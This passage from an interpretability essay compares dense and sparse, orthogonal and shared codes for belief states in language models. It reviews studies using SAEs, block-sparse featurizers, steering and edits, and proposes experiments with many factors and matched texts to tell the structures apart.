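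Even if no null group passed, the comparison is weak. If real and null groups were equally likely to pass, and five of the sixteen did, all five would be real groups about 29% of the time. The test was also harder for two of the null groups, which had 47 and 51 latents, because the best latent in a larger group is likely to be better.

Passing the test shows that no single latent contains all the information about the next token, but not that the coordinates are probabilities. The coordinates of a point in a triangle contain two independent numbers, so they could also predict the next token better than any single latent if they measured two unrelated properties of the text.

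Levinson then steered the model towards different corners, and another language model judged whether the new text matched the description of the target corner. One group that had passed the barycentric test had the highest score, 0.419, and its corners seemed to represent the third, first and second person. Most of the real groups scored within the null groups' range of 0.150 to 0.358.

The evidence for a full triangle in this group is weak, because the results fit a single line equally well. The judge could not reliably recognise text from the second-person corner, even though most points near a corner were near this one. Steering worked mainly between the other two corners. The barycentric coordinates lost their advantage in the interior, where their mean R² was about zero.

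Levinson's results therefore tentatively support the idea that a language model contains dense codes. They come from one layer of one model and do not show whether the groups are orthogonal, because Levinson did not measure the angles between them.

### Mean and spread in Llama-3.2-1B

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs about continuous quantities in *The Shape of Beliefs* by giving Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right mean and standard deviation. When the mean changed from 300 to 700 halfway through a list, the predictions soon centred on the new value. The spread of the predictions widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to its earlier level.

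The activations formed a smooth curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100. They formed another curve as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. A probe could identify the mean at every layer, with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means worked poorly on means further away, so no single direction represented the mean over the whole range.

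Sarfati and colleagues moved last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. Steering along a straight line made the predicted spread far too large when the predicted mean reached 500. Following the curve instead kept the spread much closer to 100.

These curves are relevant to density because the code for a single quantity bends through several dimensions and its position varies continuously. They are also compatible with a linear code for beliefs. Averaging the probabilities of two normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 gives two peaks and a standard deviation of about 224, not a normal distribution centred on 500. Normal distributions with different means therefore lie on a curve in the space of probabilities, and a linear copy of that space would also contain a curve. The same distributions would lie on a straight line in a code for ideal log-probabilities. The curvature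 therefore favours a code for probabilities, although the model's real predictions may differ from a normal distribution in the tails.

Sarfati and colleagues describe the two curves as orthogonal, based on a plot of principal components. The distributions could explain this. Raising the mean makes numbers above 500 more likely and numbers below it less likely, while raising the standard deviation affects both sides equally. As vectors of changes in probability, these two effects are orthogonal, so a code that roughly preserved angles would have orthogonal curves where they cross, even if the model did not generally use orthogonal subspaces.

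Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the code was factored. They tried to reconstruct the activations for every combination of mean and standard deviation by adding a shift along one curve to a shift along the other. The reconstructions were accurate near the point where the curves cross but not far from it, so this code is not a sum of one term for the mean and one for the standard deviation. The theory of Shai and colleagues does not predict such a sum here. How much we can learn about the mean from a new number depends on the standard deviation, so the two are not conditionally independent.

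## Experiments that would tell the structures apart

Most of the measurements described so far fit more than one structure. A useful experiment would give different results depending on which candidate structure is correct.

### Four candidates

The candidates differ in two ways: whether separate factors share dimensions, and whether the code inside a subspace is dense.

1. Orthogonal dense: each factor has its own subspace at right angles to the others, and its beliefs fill that subspace. Shai and colleagues propose this structure.
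2. Orthogonal sparse: groups of features have orthogonal subspaces, but each group consists of single directions, and rarely more than one is active. The pentagons in the toy model of superposition are an example.
3. Shared dense: each factor has a dense code in its own subspace, but the subspaces overlap. This is the hybrid discussed earlier.
4. Unstructured sparse: features are single directions spread over the whole space, without separate groups.

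The table gives each structure's predictions for a network with too many factors to fit in orthogonal subspaces, where each factor is rarely present. The baseline for overlap is the overlap between random subspaces drawn from the part of the space that the activations occupy.

| Measure | Orthogonal dense | Orthogonal sparse | Shared dense | Unstructured sparse | Candidates that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
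| Effective dimension of all activations | Near the width | Near the width | Near the width | Near the width | All four |
| Sum of the separate dimensions | Equals the total | Equals the total, counted by group | Exceeds the total | Exceeds the total | Both orthogonal; both others |
| Overlap against the baseline | Far below | Far below between groups | Near it | Near it | Both orthogonal; both others |
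| Joint activity of coordinates | Most non-zero together | Rarely more than one | Most non-zero together when the factor is present | Rarely more than one | Both dense; both sparse |
| SAE latents per factor as the dictionary grows | Keep increasing | Level off | Keep increasing | Level off | Both dense; both sparse |
| Agreement between SAE seeds | Subspaces agree, latents may not | Latents agree | Subspaces agree, latents may not | Latents agree | Both dense; both sparse |
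| Side effects of editing one subspace | None | None on other groups | Small, on many factors | Small, on many features | Both orthogonal; both others |

The measure in the first row can't distinguish between the four candidates, because they all fill the available space. Each of the other measures separates either the orthogonal candidates from the overlapping ones or the dense candidates from the sparse ones, so an analyst needs at least one of each kind, such as overlap and joint activity. A second measure of the same kind can check the first, but it doesn't rule out any more candidates.

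### A training experiment with too many factors

Ehrlich and colleagues varied the number of factors from two to five, but every factor was present in every context. A stronger experiment would also vary which factors are present in each context, in a network too narrow to give each factor its own subspace.

Suppose the data have 200 factors with three hidden states each, and the residual stream has 120 dimensions. The belief about each factor varies in two dimensions, so an orthogonal code would need 400 dimensions for all 200 factors and can fit at most 60. If each factor is present with probability 0.02, about four are present at once, and their beliefs vary in eight dimensions. A shared code could therefore represent all of the factors fairly accurately.

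Shai and colleagues combined the symbols of all factors into one token, but with 200 factors that would give 3²⁰⁰ possible tokens. Each factor could instead have three symbols of its own, for a total of 600. A sequence would open with a marker for each factor present. At every later step, one of these factors, picked at random, would change state and emit a symbol while the others stayed the same. The matrix for a symbol is then a tensor product with an identity matrix for every other factor, so a factored code loses no information. The network needs a belief about each factor present, because any of them could produce the next symbol.

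With these tokens, each factor produces one in 200 symbols whatever the presence probability, so researchers can vary that probability without changing how much each factor contributes to the loss. Sequences would have to be longer when more factors are present, because otherwise each factor would emit too few symbols for the belief about it to move far from its starting point.

The main comparison would vary each factor's probability of being present from 0.02 to 1. At 0.1, about 20 factors are present and their beliefs need 40 dimensions. At 0.3, about 60 are present and their beliefs need all 120 of the network's dimensions. If the planes were randomly oriented and the factors' vectors had equal length, the typical interference in one factor's plane would be 26% as long as that factor's own vector at a probability of 0.02, 58% as long at 0.1, and about equally long at 0.3. A nonlinear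 decoder could remove some of this interference by using the list of factors present, but only if their beliefs need no more dimensions than the network has.

The candidates make these predictions for 200 factors in 120 dimensions:

| Candidate | Presence of 0.02 | As presence rises to 1 | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal dense | At most 60 factors have planes, and the network ignores the rest | The number of planes and their angles stay the same | The network represents more than 60 factors |
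| Orthogonal sparse | Up to about 300 directions for single states, if the groups are pentagons | Groups hold fewer directions, until each direction has its own dimension | Beliefs vary continuously in two dimensions |
| Shared dense | All or most factors have planes, which overlap | The network drops factors until at most 60 orthogonal planes remain | The network drops most factors at low presence and keeps the rest orthogonal |
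| Unstructured sparse | Up to 600 overlapping directions for single states | The network drops directions until at most 120 orthogonal ones remain | Beliefs vary continuously in two dimensions |

At a presence of 1, both dense candidates predict orthogonal planes, so the existing experiments can't separate them. To count the factors a network represents, an analyst should fit and test each probe only on contexts in which that factor is present. A single linear readout for all contexts could not be exact for more than 60 factors, so it would miss a shared code that works well when few factors are present. The orthogonal codes may fit fewer than 60 factors, since the limit falls to 40 if each factor needs a third dimension to mark that it is present.

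Changing the number of factors or dimensions would show whether the results depend on crowding. The same network has plenty of room for 20 factors, and a network with 640 dimensions has room for 200 factors even if each uses three dimensions. If overlap appears only when factors outnumber the available planes, lack of room is the likely cause.

### Which factors share dimensions

For networks that represent all 200 factors, the average overlap is a poor way to tell whether the planes are well arranged or random. Because 200 planes cannot all be orthogonal in 120 dimensions, even the best possible arrangement has an average overlap of 0.012, compared with 0.017 for random planes.

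Changing which factors occur together gives a clearer test. Suppose the 200 factors are divided into ten topics of 20, every sequence has one topic, and each factor in that topic is present with probability 0.2. Each factor's overall probability of being present is still 0.02, and about four are still present at once. But the 20 factors in a topic need only 40 dimensions, so they can all be orthogonal to each other while sharing dimensions with factors from other topics. If training reduces interference, a shared dense code should have almost no overlap within topics and an average overlap of at least 0.013 between them. The same network trained without topics should show no such difference.

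If the overlap were equally large within and between topics, the network would be sharing dimensions without arranging them to reduce interference. If the network dropped most factors and kept the remaining planes orthogonal within and between topics, this would support a general preference for orthogonality.

### What a toy version shows

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) varied both the presence and the number of features in the ReLU toy model, using features with one direction each. The model had 20 dimensions and between 20 and 160 features. With 40 features, the share that Bal classed as having a dimension to themselves was 100% when all features were always present, 26% when each was present 70% of the time, and 2% at 40%. With 80 features, it was still 100% at 70%, but 51% at 40% and zero at 20%. The factor experiment should therefore include several presence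 probabilities between 0.2 and 1, because the share may change rapidly in that range.

The figures of 100% can't be literally correct, since at most 20 features can be orthogonal in 20 dimensions. The problem is in how Bal measures a feature's share of a dimension. The original formula scales one of the two vectors in each dot product to length one. Bal's version omits this step, so a feature the model has dropped can score 1, the same as a feature with its own dimension. An experiment on factors therefore needs to check first whether the network represents a factor at all.

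The same omission affects the most crowded case, in which 160 features were each active 1% of the time. Bal reports a score of 0.08 for every feature and suggests this may be a separate regime of "diffuse sharing". Restoring the missing step gives about 0.11, close to the 0.125 that each feature would have if all 160 shared 20 dimensions evenly, so the result looks like unstructured sparse superposition.

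Bal also found that too little training can look like superposition. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, every feature should get its own dimension. But after 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features appeared to be in superposition when each was active 5% of the time, and 82% when each was active 1% of the time. After 8,000 steps, none did. Rare features occur in few training batches, so the model learns them slowly. The token design described above reduces this problem by giving every factor the same number of symbols at each presence level, but rare factors still occur in fewer sequences. Researchers should continue training until the overlap stops changing, and use the 640-dimensional network as a control.

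Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is another possible confounder. In the word model of Prieto and colleagues, related words formed clear clusters when the model had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay. An experiment with topics should run with and without weight decay, because the penalty could pull related factors together where the hypothesis predicts they will separate.

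Each proposed token belongs to one factor, so a network can separate the factors more easily than in the experiments of Shai and colleagues, where each token combined symbols from all five. A success would show only that networks keep factors separate when the tokens already separate them, so a second design would have to combine symbols from small groups of factors. Some factors should also have distinct belief states that give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. The activations could then show whether the network stores beliefs or only what it needs to predict the next symbol.

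### Matched texts for pretrained models

Levinson notes that no evaluation tools can yet confirm a belief state for ordinary text, where the correct beliefs are unknown. Matched texts can still test whether the codes are separate and orthogonal.

Suppose an analyst writes each of several hundred passages in four versions, in the past or present tense and with a first- or third-person narrator. All versions end with the same sentence, and the analyst compares the activations at its last token, so that differences in the current word can't affect the result. If h₀₀, h₀₁, h₁₀ and h₁₁ are the activations for the four versions, a factored code requires

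h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀ = 0.

The terms for tense and narrator cancel. In the earlier code (s, c × s), where c is colour and s is shape, the same sum over the four coloured shapes is (0, 4), so the test detects that the code is not factored. With real activations the sum will not be exactly zero, so the analyst can compare its length with the effects of changing tense or narrator alone, and with the same sum for paraphrases that change neither concept.

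An analyst can find a concept's subspace by running PCA on the differences in activations between versions of a text that change only that concept, which extends vary-one analysis to text. Two values of a concept may give little more than a line, so a test for density needs more values or texts that reveal the concept gradually. For example, a story could contain zero to five clues about its setting. As the clues accumulate, a dense code should move through intermediate positions, while a code with one direction for each place should have only one direction active at a time.

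Noise in these estimates makes subspaces look more orthogonal than they are. Suppose two concepts have directions 60 degrees apart, each estimated direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the true one, and the errors are unrelated. The estimated directions will be about 76 degrees apart, and their overlap will fall from 0.25 to 0.06. An analyst can detect this by splitting the passages into two halves and estimating each concept's subspace separately on each half. If the two estimates for the same concept barely overlap, a low overlap between different concepts is weak evidence that their subspaces are orthogonal.

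Matched texts can also differ in more than the intended concept. Changing a story from past to present tense may make it sound less formal, and the subspace for tense would then include formality. Writing each version in several ways helps, unless they all introduce the same difference.

### A baseline from the model's own activations

The baseline should reflect how unevenly the activations use the space. One way is to draw random vectors from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, and pair them up to form planes. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components and many of them are substantial, the average squared cosine between two such vectors is roughly

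(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)².

For example, if all the variance in a 4,096-dimensional model lay equally along 50 components, two random directions would have an average squared cosine of 0.02, and two random planes would overlap by about 0.04. A measured overlap of 0.01 between two planes would then be far above chance for the full width, but only a quarter of the 0.04 baseline.

This baseline can also be too high. If one principal component held half the variance, it would appear in most of the random vectors and raise their average squared cosine above 0.1, even if the rest of the variance were spread over thousands of components. Almost any pair of concepts would then look unusually orthogonal. Some coordinates of the residual stream do hold a disproportionate share of the variance. The analyst can remove such components from both the concepts and the baseline, or build the baseline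 from differences between random pairs of passages. A conclusion is weak if it holds for only one of these choices.

### Edits and their effects on other concepts

Edits test whether the model's later layers keep two concepts apart. The analyst replaces the part of an activation in concept A's subspace with the part from a matched text, as in belief patching, and measures how the predictions about concept B change. The change may be legitimate, because changing A in the text itself can also affect B. A suitable score is therefore

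side effect of A on B = [Δ_B(edit A) − Δ_B(text A)] / Δ_B(text B).

Δ_B is the change in the log-odds of words that distinguish the values of B. The three terms are this change after editing A in the activations, rewriting A in the text, and rewriting B in the text. A score of zero means that editing A in the activations affects B no more than rewriting A in the text would.

If concepts have orthogonal subspaces that later layers read separately, all these scores should be near zero. If the subspaces overlap, the pairs that overlap most should show the largest side effects. Checking this relation over many pairs is more informative than an average score, because edits can cause damage for other reasons. For instance, an edited activation may be unlike any that the model produces from text.

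In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) ran part of this test on months and weekdays in layer 8 of Mistral-7B. They trained an SAE whose units are groups of directions and, for each concept, chose the group that best distinguished its names from other tokens. On prompts that called for a month, the model gave month names a total probability of 86.1%. Removing the part of the activation in the month group's subspace lowered this to 40.9%, while removing the part in the weekday group's subspace lowered it only to 84.7%. On prompts that called for a weekday, the total probability of weekday names fell from 90.0% to 45.2% when the weekday group's part was removed, and to 88.9% when the month group's part was removed.

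Adding vectors had slightly larger side effects. On other prompts, month names started with a probability of 5.6%. Adding a vector from the month group raised it to 78.7%, while adding one from the weekday group raised it to at most 8.3%. Weekday names started at 5.0%, and adding a vector from the month group raised that to at most 12.0%. Random vectors of the same length never raised either probability above 5.9%.

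These edits are selective, but both dense candidates predict small side effects for a single pair of concepts. Dalili and Mahdavi also do not compare the side effects with those of changing the text, where mentioning a month might well make weekday names more likely. They measure the total probability of all month names, so they would miss an edit that replaced one month with another.

Successful steering alone is even weaker evidence about the angles between concepts. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, the best predictor of steering in real models was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between two groups of activations divided by their spread. In synthetic data with known true directions, this ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched the true one, and −0.01 with the largest cosine between true directions.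 Good steering may therefore show that an analyst has found the right direction, but not that other concepts are orthogonal to it.

### Planting several factors in text

Jerpelea's method of planting one factor in natural-looking text could connect the synthetic and pretrained tests. Researchers could plant dozens of factors, each active in only a few documents. They would know which factors were present and could calculate the correct beliefs, while a model trained on these documents would also have to learn ordinary grammar and topics. Training models of several widths on the same documents would repeat the main comparison under more realistic conditions.

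When several factors are planted at once, two steering vectors may both make the same word more likely. The joint beliefs are then no longer exact products of the separate beliefs, as in the earlier example of the exclamation mark. This could make the code look less factored even if the network is biased towards factored codes. Researchers would need to calculate the exact joint beliefs, at least for small groups of factors, and compare the network with both the joint and the separate beliefs.

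### Calibration on artificial activations

Before measuring a real network, an analyst can test the method on artificial activations of all four kinds. The datasets should have the same number of dimensions, similar total variance and the same amount of noise, so that only the structure differs. A second analyst who doesn't know which dataset is which could then run the full procedure. If it classifies a sparse dataset as dense, it can't support a claim of density in a language model.

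Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, already built such activations for the shared dense candidate. They made 300,000 activations, each the sum of four features from a set of 128 known ones. Half the features are line segments and half are curved shapes such as circles, helices and tori. Giving each feature its own orthogonal subspace would take about 190 to 260 dimensions, but the space has only 128, so the features overlap.

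Calibration is especially important for counts of SAE latents. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if fewer latents are active than a feature has dimensions, an SAE needs more and more latents to reconstruct the feature more precisely. For a plane, halving the error requires about twice as many latents if only one can be active at a time, whereas two latents are enough if both can be active.

Even then, an SAE with the usual penalty on the sum of its entries can benefit from extra latents. To reach a point at distance 1 along the diagonal between two axes, two latents on the axes need entries of 0.71 each, which sum to 1.41, while one latent along the diagonal needs an entry of 1. Dalili and Mahdavi show that this reduction makes an extra direction worthwhile on average, even though it doesn't expand what the dictionary can reconstruct. Their result does not cover SAEs that instead keep a fixed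 number of entries.

Their test on artificial activations with known subspaces used that second kind of SAE and showed that the count can miss small dense features. When they cut the number of active entries from 64 to 32, the number of latents that accounted for most of the activity in a 16-dimensional feature's subspace rose from about 32 to 647. For a four-dimensional feature, it stayed near 8. A factor with a two-dimensional belief might therefore produce no visible growth. The count can also rise for single directions, if an SAE splits a broad concept such as "animal" into narrower ones.

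Matching latents by their directions alone is also unreliable. In Bal's toy model, each of 22 known features had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.9 to its direction, ignoring sign. Two of these latents never fired when their feature was present in a well-trained SAE, and 17 never did in a poorly trained one. Two features that point in opposite directions can share a best-matching latent that fires for only one of them. Comparisons between seeds should therefore check when latents fire as well as their directions.

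### Blocks instead of single directions

A block-sparse SAE replaces single latents with small groups of directions, called blocks. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, describe an activation as

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G,

where the rows of D_g are the directions in block g and z_g lists the coordinates along them. Only a few blocks are active at once. In two of their three versions, the SAE keeps the k blocks with the longest vectors z_g and sets the rest to zero. This makes the code sparse across blocks but allows it to be dense inside each one. Since selection depends only on length, rotating the axes within a block changes nothing.

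These blocks suit the shared dense candidate better than ordinary latents do. They can overlap, and the active ones can still be linearly independent if their dimensions add up to no more than the width. The four factors in the training example meet this condition, since they use eight dimensions out of 120. In Fel and colleagues' test on known shapes, single blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE.

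Scores were lower in Jerpelea and Ananthram's harder test, where their blocks had an average R² of 0.77, against 0.36 for single latents. Grouping an ordinary SAE's latents after training raised its score to 0.65 at best. When features tended to occur together, this fell to 0.59, while the block method still scored 0.77. An analyst using ordinary SAEs could therefore confuse related concepts with a single dense subspace more easily than one using the block method.

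A block can merge separate features, and a single feature can split across blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that one block sometimes contained up to three separate line features, which would look like a three-dimensional subspace. Other features split across two nearly orthogonal blocks, so an analyst could mistake one dense factor for two orthogonal ones. Matching the number of blocks to the number of features did not prevent this. Allowing eight active blocks when only four features were present made every feature split. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) also notes that training an SAE with blocks does not ensure that a concept ends up in a single block.

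Repeating the training with different random seeds can expose many of these splits. Over ten seeds, every feature in the artificial data appeared in a single block at least once, although some split in other runs. If two orthogonal blocks merge in another run, they are poor evidence for two factors. Jerpelea and Ananthram also changed the selection rule so that overlapping blocks compete. On the correlated data, this raised the share of shapes that the method recovered well from 77% to 90%.

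Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether the unit in GPT-2 that best detects a family of words, such as weekdays, also identifies which member is present. A single six-dimensional block identified the member with an average accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 68.9% for up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE, though the blocks reconstructed the activations slightly less well. One block responded to days, months, years and seasons, and put them in separate regions. A block like this is not necessarily a factor, because it could contain several concepts that rarely occur together. Its coordinates therefore need the same tests for joint activity as any other subspace.

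The number of dimensions a block uses can also overstate the dimension of the concept it represents. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun gave each block 16 dimensions, found that it rarely used more than about four, and concluded that most concepts in the vision model DINOv3 have two to four dimensions. In Dalili and Mahdavi's artificial data, however, groups matched to one-dimensional features had an average effective rank of 7.1, and a penalty that discourages unused dimensions lowered it only to 4.2. The two studies use different methods and measures of rank, so this does not refute the DINOv3 result. But a block with four active dimensions is evidence of a four-dimensional concept only if the same method finds about one dimension for a one-dimensional feature.
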